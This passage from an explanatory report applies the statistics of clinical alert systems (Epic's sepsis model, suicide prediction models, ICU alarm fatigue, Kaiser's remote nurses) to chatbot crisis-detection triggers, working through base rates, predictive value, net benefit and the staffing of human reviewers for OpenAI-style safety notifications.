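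Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Epic's reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 was based on that definition. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of American health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

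The Michigan team and Epic cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time, and whom the model flagged. The Michigan team described them as only 7% of the sepsis cases, while Epic, in a statement to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, called them patients "who otherwise might have been missed". There was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether that ratio is worthwhile depends on the burden of an unnecessary alert and the benefit of an early one, and sensitivity and specificity measure neither.

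These results are for the first version of Epic's model, which Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Michigan's was also one of the worse results. Outside studies of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### What the second version improved

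*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits. The updated version was better at all four health systems. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold score | Base rate | Specificity | Predictive value |
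|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

Michigan's predictive value rose only from 12% to 13%, even though the sensitivity was nearly twice as high as in the 2021 study at the same specificity. The base rate was lower than in 2021, partly because the researchers used another definition of sepsis and excluded some early cases. At the 2021 base rate, the new model's predictive value would have been about 20%. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but the predictive value there was still higher than Michigan's because the specificity was much higher.

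The first column shows that Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share of cases as Michigan did with a threshold of 14. This should concern any company that uses one threshold everywhere. A chatbot company serves teenagers and adults in many languages, and the sensitivity of a single threshold could differ greatly between these groups. The company would have to measure each group separately to find out.

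The definition of the event matters as much as the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, compared with 1.2% under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting. The model ranked patients better under the stricter reporting definition (AUROC 0.94 versus 0.89), but a smaller share of the visits it flagged involved sepsis (6.8% versus 11.4%) at thresholds that balanced sensitivity with specificity. Likewise, a company that narrows its definition of a crisis could report a better AUROC while sending a larger share of false alerts.

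### The same sum for a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated that this was 1.2 million people. In September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. At the same rate, more than 1.5 million of them would have such conversations each week.

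OpenAI has not published error rates for its trigger, so the calculation uses assumed ones. Every row of the table has a sensitivity of 90% and one of two specificities. The last two rows replace suicidal statements with a much rarer event, which affects 1 user in 100,000 in a given week.

| Event | Assumed specificity | True flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 99% | 1,350,000 | 9,985,000 | 12% |
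| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 99.9% | 1,350,000 | 998,500 | 57% |
| 1 user in 100,000 | 99% | 9,000 | 9,999,900 | 0.09% |
| 1 user in 100,000 | 99.9% | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% |

The first row has the same predictive value as the Epic model at Michigan. The imaginary classifier is far better, with a likelihood ratio of 90 instead of 1.9, but the event it detects is about 44 times rarer. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine million false flags a week, but most flags for the rare event would still be false. To make half of them correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9991%.

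In a footnote to its estimate, OpenAI compares detecting dangerous conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations.

The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason: it came from a detection system that makes mistakes. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially as its methods improve. If the system had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and OpenAI just counted its flags, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms and the true share would be about 0.06%. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether it corrected for this. With a true share of 0.06%, the predictive value in the first row would drop from 12% to about 5%.

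A classifier's specificity can also be much lower per user than per message. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 1,000, and a user with no suicidal thoughts sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so a specificity of 99.9% per message becomes roughly 90% per user. In practice, errors cluster because someone writing a crime novel may cause dozens of false flags while most people cause none, so the true per-user figure would be higher than 90%. A company that publishes a specificity should still say whether it is per user or per message.

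Test sets can overstate the share of flags that will be correct in actual use. Developers often test a classifier on a collection in which half the conversations are real cases, since a random sample of traffic would contain almost none. On such a collection, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct in 99% of its flags, compared with only 12% on ChatGPT's traffic.

### What a user says and what a user will do

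So far, a "true" flag has meant that the user wrote something suicidal. Anyone who reads the conversation can check this, although readers may disagree about irony or fiction. But nobody can tell from the conversation whether the user will attempt suicide. A user who describes a plan and never acts on it is a true positive for a system that detects suicidal statements and a false positive for one that predicts attempts.

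By a rough calculation, far more ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week than die by suicide. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die at the same rate, there would be about 1,900 suicides a week among a billion users, while 1.5 million users show such signs. Even if everyone who died had shown these signs to ChatGPT that week, which is surely not the case, only about 1 in 780 of the users who showed them would die in the same week.

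This doesn't justify ignoring the other 779. Someone planning suicide is in distress now and may need help whether or not they would have acted, so a trigger that offers a helpline or asks a friend to check in only needs to detect what the user said. But OpenAI's rule for reporting possible violence to the police depends on predicting whether the user will act. Attacks are probably much rarer than 1 user in 100,000 in a week, so the bottom half of the table is more relevant to police reports than the top half.

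### How well models predict suicide

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict suicide, using medical histories that a chatbot company doesn't have. Belsher and colleagues reviewed the prediction models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). According to a summary by SMI Adviser, an American service for clinicians who treat serious mental illness, the models sorted people by risk well, but for most models, fewer than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

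A model can distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients well and still produce mostly false alarms. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes one of the best-known models, which used health records and depression questionnaires to score visits to American mental health clinics. The AUROC was 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths, and the 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the later suicides. Yet only 5.4% of the patients in that top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

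*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and found that the algorithms were no more accurate than the older questionnaires. In studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms identified 45% of suicides at a specificity of 95%. With 0.7% of patients dying by suicide in a year, that gives a positive predictive value of 6%. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the positive predictive value was 17%.

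Some individual studies had reported much better figures, and Spittal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to study design. Many had compared patients who harmed themselves with a similar number who did not, which makes a rare event look common, as does a chatbot test set in which half the cases are crises. Such designs also tend to exaggerate accuracy. For self-harm, they gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 in the studies that followed a whole group.

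Spittal and colleagues then asked how often an algorithm's flags would be correct in different populations if it had a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they found on average. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, two-thirds of its flags for repeat self-harm would be correct. For suicide in the same group (2% in a year), 17% of flags would be correct, and for suicide in the general population, 0.1%. A chatbot's users are much more like the general population than like patients leaving hospital.

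A shorter time window can lower a score's predictive value because fewer people have the event within it. This matters for interventions like a police visit, which concern the next few hours. NEWS ranks patients better over 24 hours than over a whole hospital stay, but its predictive value can still be lower over 24 hours. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on American veterans. Of those it placed in the top 5% by risk, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days and only 0.2% within a week.

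In 2022 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, advised against this kind of prediction. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, staff should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should instead look at what each person needs and how to keep that person safe. A hospital can do this for everyone who arrives after self-harm, because they are few enough and already in the building. A company with a billion users cannot do this for each one, so it must either select some users or give all of them the same thing.

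### When a low predictive value is good enough

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) dispute NICE's conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They criticise NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) for including only two studies. Their own review of 167 models found five that predicted well when other researchers tested them on new patients. But only 8% of the models had ever been tested this way, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias.

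Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, raise the better objection that nobody can call a predictive value too low without knowing what happens to the people who are flagged. If the response does no harm and helps in other ways, for example by preventing accidental deaths, a low value may be fine. Fazel helped develop one of the models they defend, but the argument doesn't depend on that model.

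An economic study by Ross and colleagues estimated how well a suicide prediction model would have to perform to be cost-effective in American primary care. At a specificity of 95%, a safety plan with follow-up phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. The outpatient model's rates of 5.4% and 0.26% exceed all of these thresholds, but it scored patients at mental health clinics, where suicide is more common than in primary care.

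Spittal and colleagues reply that such a model still misses more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves, and that these people lose the chance of treatment. This is a strong reason not to use a score to turn patients away, but a weaker reason not to use a trigger that adds something, such as a helpline banner, for people who would otherwise get nothing. The trigger would do harm if a parent or a company took the absence of an alert as proof that a user was safe.

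The defenders' argument can be turned into a formula. Let p be the probability that a person is a true case. Let B be the benefit of acting if they are, and H the harm of acting if they are not, both compared with doing nothing. The expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Acting is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

act when p > H / (H + B)

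If helping a true case does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the company should act at any risk above 1%. If the two are equal, it should act only above 50%. A slow or clumsy response raises the threshold. For example, if a message reaches a parent three days late, B shrinks, so the company needs to be more certain before it sends one.

The formula requires a well-calibrated probability, but developers often don't check calibration. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked it for only 9% of the suicide models. A chatbot company could check its own classifier by having people read a few thousand conversations at each score level and count the real cases.

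The average over all flags can also hide the users for whom acting is a mistake. A predictive value of about 12% could come from 100 flagged users who each have a 12% risk, or from 10 users with an 80% risk and 90 with a 4% risk. If the threshold for messaging a parent were 10%, the company should message everyone in the first group but only the 10 high-risk users in the second. The company should therefore compare the threshold, H / (H + B), with the risk of the user who barely qualifies for a flag.

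### A helpline message and a police visit

*Net benefit* puts the threshold formula to work on a whole system. It counts the true flags and subtracts the false ones, with each false flag weighted by how much harm it does relative to the good of a true one:

net benefit = true flags − false flags × (H / B)

Researchers usually divide this by the number of people and write the weight as t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold probability. This weight equals H / B because t = H / (H + B). They then plot the result over a range of thresholds, so that readers who disagree about the harms can each find the result at their own threshold. The Massachusetts researchers did this for Epic's second model and found a higher net benefit under Sepsis-3 and the reporting definition than under a third definition used for public health surveillance.

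For a chatbot, the values of H and B are partly moral judgments and nobody has measured them, so the next table uses invented values. In these, a mistaken helpline message does a thousandth as much harm as a correct one does good, which puts the threshold at about 0.1%. A mistaken police visit does half as much harm as a correct one does good, which puts the threshold at 33%. The numbers are per million users, with 90% sensitivity as before.

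| Event and specificity | True flags | False flags | Net benefit of a helpline message | Net benefit of a police visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal statement, 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 1,340 | −3,643 |
| Suicidal statement, 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 1,349 | 851 |
| 1 user in 100,000, 99% | 9 | 10,000 | −1 | −4,991 |
| 1 user in 100,000, 99.9% | 9 | 1,000 | 8 | −491 |

Each column's unit is the good done by one correct response of that kind, so the numbers can't be compared across the last two columns. A negative number means that doing nothing would be better.

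The helpline message is worthwhile for suicidal statements even though, at 99% specificity, seven out of eight recipients didn't need it. Showing it only to flagged users also beats showing it to everyone, which would reach all 1,500 true cases per million but bother 998,500 other people, for a net benefit of about 500. This supports Anthropic's low threshold for Claude's banner, if a mistaken banner is almost harmless. If users saw so many banners that they began to ignore them, B would fall.

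The one positive number in the police column is misleading because it counts a police visit as a benefit to anyone who has written something suicidal. A visit is most useful to someone who is about to act, and the great majority of people who write about suicide are not. For them, a visit may be frightening and humiliating, and it can turn violent. The net benefit of a police visit should therefore be calculated with the act itself as the event, as in the last two rows, where it is well below zero. No plausible improvement in the classifier alone would make it positive.

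A second check before the police are involved can help, because it starts from a higher base rate. In the first row, 12% of flagged users are true cases, compared with 0.15% of all users. If a reviewer recognises 90% of the true cases and dismisses 95% of the false ones, the predictive value rises from 12% to about 71%, while the sensitivity of the whole chain falls from 90% to 81%. These assumptions are again generous, since a realistic short story that the software wrongly flags may mislead the reviewer as well. The calculation also leaves out how many people it would take to read 11 million flags a week.

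Matching the response to the level of risk makes more sense than looking for one ideal threshold. A company could show a helpline at a risk of 0.1%, send the conversation to a reviewer at 5%, and contact the police only in the few cases where a person has found specific evidence of immediate danger. NEWS2 and OpenAI already grade their responses this way. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that some content had escaped its filters because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was "tuning those thresholds". It did not say how many more false flags it would accept in return.

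### Estimating the cases a trigger misses

A company can estimate how many suicidal statements its trigger missed by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, although it cannot count the suicides it failed to foresee.

In the first row of the chatbot table, the trigger flags about 11 million of a billion users and leaves 989 million unflagged. Suppose reviewers read the week's conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and find 15 with explicit suicidal planning or intent. That rate, 0.015%, implies roughly 150,000 missed cases among all unflagged users. If reviewers also sample the flags and estimate that about 1.35 million were correct, the trigger caught 1.35 million of about 1.5 million total cases, an estimated sensitivity of 90%.

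With only 15 cases, the estimate is subject to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 25 cases, which corresponds to between 83,000 and 245,000 missed users and a sensitivity between 85% and 94%. That would be precise enough to tell a good trigger from a poor one, because a trigger with a sensitivity of 50% would miss 750,000 users, and the same sample would contain about 76 of them.

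Reviewers' mistakes could cause more error than chance. If they wrongly judged 1 harmless user in 10,000 to be suicidal, they would add 10 false cases to the 15 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one finds. Reviewers will also miss some cases, especially indirect ones, and the company would need to mix in known examples to measure how often.

Random sampling fails for very rare events. If an event affects 1 user in 100,000 and the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, only 1,000 users in a billion are missed cases, and a sample of 100,000 would usually contain none. Finding none would be consistent with up to about 30,000 missed cases, three times the total number of cases. The company can do better by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. If it reads 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, each missed case in the first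 group counts as 100 and each one in the second as 10,000. This makes the estimate more precise if most missed cases scored just below the threshold. If the classifier gives a very low score to someone who plans an attack in coded language, the estimate still depends on whether the small sample from the second group happens to include that case.

Sampling also means that strangers read private conversations that nothing had flagged as dangerous. A company could reduce the intrusion by removing names and having a separate language model screen the conversations first, though that model might miss the same cases as the trigger. The company would also have to decide beforehand what to do when a reader finds someone in immediate danger, since it could not help that person if it had removed every link to their account.

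## Alert fatigue, human review and what happens after an alert

Hospital staff dismiss a large share of the alerts they receive and sometimes leave a real warning unanswered, so the assumption in the calculations so far, that someone acts on every alert, does not hold. An AI company's reviewers face a similar stream of flags. The parents, friends and police officers they contact have very different powers from a hospital doctor.

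### How false alarms reduce the response

The earlier rule for acting on a flag also applies to a nurse deciding whether to answer an alarm, except that the nurse bears the burden of leaving another task and walking to a bed whether or not the alarm is real. If that burden is C and the benefit of answering a real alarm is B, answering is worthwhile when p, the nurse's estimate of the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds C / B. The nurse learns p from experience, so each false alarm lowers the expected value of answering the next one.

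In an invented example, a nurse new to a ward assumes that an alarm is as likely to be real as false, but gives that assumption only as much weight as having seen one real alarm and one false one. After k false alarms in a row, the nurse's estimate of the chance that the next alarm is real falls to 1 / (k + 2). If answering is worthwhile only when that chance is above 5%, the nurse should stop answering after 18 false alarms. The nurse then no longer finds out which alarms were real, so the estimate would stay low even if the hospital bought better monitors.

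*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) mentions probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. If 10% of alerts are real and staff answer a random 10% of all alerts, they answer only about 10% of the real ones. A trigger with a sensitivity of 90% would then lead to action in about 9% of true cases.

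### Alarms in intensive care

The best-known count of hospital alarms is in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014). The study recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients over 31 days in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

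Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. They judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrode readings, caused 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were also false.

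Many of the true alarms were of no use either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal if it continues. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm by itself, there were 168 true alarms for it, but only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff had to find those 12 among the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms that sounded that month.

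Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their figures show the conditions for alarm fatigue but don't measure the fatigue itself. They also describe a 2010 death at a prestigious American medical centre. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

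### Fatigue, workload and sensible dismissal

Staff may ignore an alert because earlier false alarms have worn them down, because they have too much other work, or because they rightly judge that it is not worth acting on. The reason matters because sending fewer alerts reduces fatigue and hiring more staff reduces workload, but neither improves a bad alert.

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccination, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If that effect compounds, a clinician who averages four reminders per visit accepts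 each about a third as often as a clinician who averages one (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. A clinician who had overridden a reminder had an 88% chance of overriding it again.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. This counts against workload as the main cause, although a yearly total doesn't show how rushed someone was when the reminder appeared. Clinicians didn't get used to the reminders either. Of six new ones, only a flu vaccine reminder had a high acceptance rate that later declined, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Other research does point to habituation. In a study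 that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to pop-ups about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

In the New York study, the researchers could not identify sensible dismissals because they had no practical way to check which of more than a million alerts deserved a response. For example, a doctor treating a patient's chest pain may be right to leave a cholesterol test for another day. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which could mean either that they were dangerously inattentive or that the warnings were nearly worthless.

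In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one hospital worker says that alerts in the electronic record cause no fatigue because they are so ineffective that staff don't rely on them. A hospital that measured fatigue only by asking staff how tired of alerts they felt would get a reassuring answer, even though the alerts were achieving nothing. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and there is little evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects it.

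An AI company is in a better position to find out why reviewers dismiss alerts. It could add conversations that experts have already judged to be real emergencies to its reviewers' queue, without marking them, and vary the share of false flags and the length of the queue. If reviewers miss more of these cases when the share of false flags rises but the amount of reading stays the same, the cause is fatigue. If they miss more only when the queue gets longer, the cause is workload. If they catch nearly all of them while dismissing most other flags, they are probably right to dismiss the others, and the company should improve its flagging software instead of retraining its staff.

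### Fewer alerts and tiers of urgency

Some alarms are easy to remove. One patient in San Francisco had a lasting irregular heartbeat at about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Over six days the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent message.

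A fall in the share of alerts that staff override can overstate success, because removing alerts that nobody accepts lowers the share even if staff are no more attentive to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that nobody ever accepted, they would then accept 7 of 50, which is an override rate of 86%. To show that attention has improved, the hospital would need to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

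A chatbot company could reduce reviewers' workload by grouping all of a user's flags into one case, so that an evening of despairing messages doesn't produce forty separate reviews. It would have to reopen the case when the user's messages include something new, such as a suicide method or a date, because repeated flags can also mean that the user is getting worse.

Tiers of urgency are another common remedy, but they reduce the burden only if the hospital sorts alarms by what staff should do about them. The San Francisco monitors already had tiers, giving three beeps continually, two beeps, one beep or a silent text message depending on the alarm. For one rhythm disturbance that needs no treatment, according to guidelines, the manufacturer's default was the silent message, but the hospital had raised it to two beeps. That alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of those alarms were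 false.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies, and so has software that learns which alerts each prescriber tends to ignore and stops showing them. Such software is risky because it will learn to hide good alerts if a doctor ignores them out of fatigue.

### Pop-ups and passive warnings

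A pop-up is harder to miss than an icon, but it interrupts clinicians' work. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Staff at these clinics did not ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The risk was at or above the 2% threshold in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). Of these, 289 were randomly assigned to a pop-up. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's record.

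| | Pop-up | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 22% | 4% |

A year earlier, without any alert, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, so the passive warning did no better than no warning. The pop-up did much better, but clinicians recorded no assessment in nearly half the visits where they had said they would do one. Counting clicks on the pop-up would therefore have overestimated its effect by about a factor of two.

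The trial was too small to show whether pop-ups prevent suicide attempts. Vanderbilt's records contain no suicide attempts in either group within 30 days, although the average predicted risk of a little over 3% implies about 19 among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk, or some patients made attempts that never reached the records.

The trial also provides little evidence about fatigue, because its 71 clinicians received only 289 pop-ups in six months, an average of four each. A reviewer who gets a dozen cases an hour may respond very differently. Still, a tenfold difference in the decision to assess is a good reason not to leave serious cases on a dashboard for reviewers to notice. It also gives some support to OpenAI's practice of sending parents text messages and phone notifications as well as email.

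### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, has nurses review software alerts before ward staff receive them. Its Advance Alert Monitor programme in Northern California calculates each ward patient's risk of deterioration from the electronic record in real time. When the risk passes the threshold, the software alerts a nurse who works remotely. The nurse reads the patient's record, and the findings then go to the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who are getting worse outside intensive care (HealthDay, 2020).

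This arrangement sends the false alarms to people who have no patients of their own, so reviewing them doesn't take time away from patient care. Ward staff and response teams hear only about cases that a colleague already considers worth their time, which should keep their estimate of p high.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the staggered start to evaluate it in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. In 43,949 (8%) of 548,838 hospital stays, the patient's risk reached the alert threshold. The programme was running for 15,487 of these stays. The other 28,462 were at hospitals that had not started it yet, so nobody received an alert.

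Patients in the first group were less likely to die within 30 days of the alert. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 20% of patients would have died without the programme, for example, a relative risk of 0.84 would mean about 17% died with it.

This comparison includes everyone who reached the threshold, even patients whose alerts the remote nurses decided not to pass on, so any deaths resulting from wrongly dismissed alerts would have counted against the programme. It excludes patients who deteriorated without ever reaching the threshold, so it does not measure the software's own failures to flag deteriorating patients.

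Kaiser did not randomise which patients got the programme, so the result is an association. Hospitals joined over two and a half years, and anything else that improved care in that time could account for part of the difference. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, list the study among those whose design is open to such biases. The study also tested the software, the nurses and the response teams together. No hospital sent the same alerts straight to the ward for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the filter.

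### How much OpenAI's reviewers can read

Like Kaiser, OpenAI has people review alerts before they reach the recipient. A small trained team checks every Trusted Contact notification and aims to do so in under an hour. Staff who review possible violence work in secure systems with limited access to user information, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban.

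When a record was unclear, someone at a Kaiser hospital could examine the patient, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has only more text to consult.

OpenAI has many more users than Kaiser has patients, and the size of its review team is not public. The next table uses the earlier example of a billion weekly users, of whom 1.5 million make explicit suicidal statements, and a trigger with 90% sensitivity. It assumes that each case takes five minutes to review and that a reviewer spends a full 40 hours a week reading cases, so each reviewer handles 480 cases a week.

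| Cases to review | Number per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, 99% specificity | 11,335,000 | 23,600 |
| All flags, 99.9% specificity | 2,348,500 | 4,900 |
| Only the correct flags | 1,350,000 | 2,800 |
| All flags from 1% of users, 99% specificity | 113,350 | 240 |

Reading every flag in the first row would take 23,600 people, far more than a small team. A team of 100 could read 48,000 cases a week, or 0.4% of those flags, so automated stages would have to discard the other 99.6% before human review.

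This puts a ceiling on sensitivity that better software cannot raise. If reviewers must approve every notification, then

sensitivity of the whole chain ≤ cases reviewed / true cases

With 48,000 reviews, the team can reach at most 3.2% of the 1.5 million true cases, even if every case it receives is real. In the third row, a perfect filter that removed all the false flags would still leave 1.35 million correct ones, 28 times what the team could read, so most of what the software discards at that point is real suicidal talk.

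OpenAI does not promise to notify someone about every suicidal statement, only about those that suggest a serious safety concern. A team of 100 could still find most of the gravest cases if the software reliably ranked them first. The ceiling applies to suicidal statements in general, and because of it, the company's working definition of "serious" depends partly on how many reviewers it employs. If the number of flags doubles and the team stays the same size, a user's messages have to appear more serious before a reviewer sees them.

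The last row of the table is more encouraging. OpenAI can notify someone only if the user has a linked parent or a trusted contact, so it needs to review only those users' flags. If they were 1% of all users and typical of the rest, 240 reviewers could read every flag. Users who sign up for such a service may be more likely than others to need it, which would raise the number of reviewers required. A company that enrols more families has to hire reviewers in proportion or raise its threshold.

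The one-hour target makes staffing harder because flags do not arrive evenly through the day. Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour and 130 arrive each hour between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. By 1 a.m., 150 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait an hour and a half. The same team may have spare time all morning and still meet its target on average. Reviewing the most serious cases first protects those users, but people whose risk the software has underestimated wait longer.

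Reviewers are also subject to alert fatigue. With 99% specificity, 88% of the flags in the first row are false, almost the same share as Drew and colleagues found in intensive care. Stricter automated filtering would give reviewers a higher share of real cases, and they would probably read the queue more carefully, but the filter would remove some true cases before anyone could review them. To judge whether the benefit outweighed that loss, the company would have to follow a sample of everyone it flagged, as Escobar and colleagues did, including people whose cases never reached a reviewer.

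### What a parent or friend can do with a notification

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software texts the medical emergency team when a patient's score reaches 7. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's response. The hospital expects the team to arrive within 10 minutes and finish its assessment within 30. The team's doctors can order tests, give drugs and fluids, and move the patient to intensive care. In 37.5% of cases the team gave only advice, compared with 13% before the hospital automated the alerts. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, but a specialist had examined the patient before making that judgment.

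The Stanford alert that Gallo and colleagues studied goes to the patient's own nurse and doctor rather than an outside team, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. They decide for themselves what to do next.

Mental health care can work in a similar way. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* describes an app for treating body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Users' answers to weekly questions set off 12 risk alerts. Clinicians telephoned the users, reached them within hours in all but one case, assessed the risk in depth and made or reviewed a safety plan. They judged everyone they assessed to be at low risk of attempting suicide in the near future. These alerts would all count as false alarms for an imminent attempt, but the users still talked to a professional and had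 a plan in case their risk rose.

A trusted contact receives only OpenAI's short notification, with a link to advice on difficult conversations. The contact can do things no hospital team can, such as stay the night or lock away medicines, and may know the user well enough to recognise a bad week. But they can't read the messages, so they have to rely on the reviewer's judgment.

People with less expertise may also defer more to alerts. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings more than four times as often as physicians did, and suggest less training in pharmacology may be one reason. A parent who has never assessed suicide risk has even less basis for doubting a notification, and may react to a mistaken one as if it were certain.

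OpenAI withholds the transcript to protect the user's privacy, and there is a good case for doing so. A teenager's chats may also contain complaints about the parent or questions about sex, and teenagers who expect their parents to read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to another one. The company could make its messages more useful without quoting the chat. A doctor who hears that a patient's NEWS2 score is 7 rather than 5 knows the case is more urgent without learning anything about the patient's life. A notification could give the time of the conversation and say whether the contact should call now or within a day or so.

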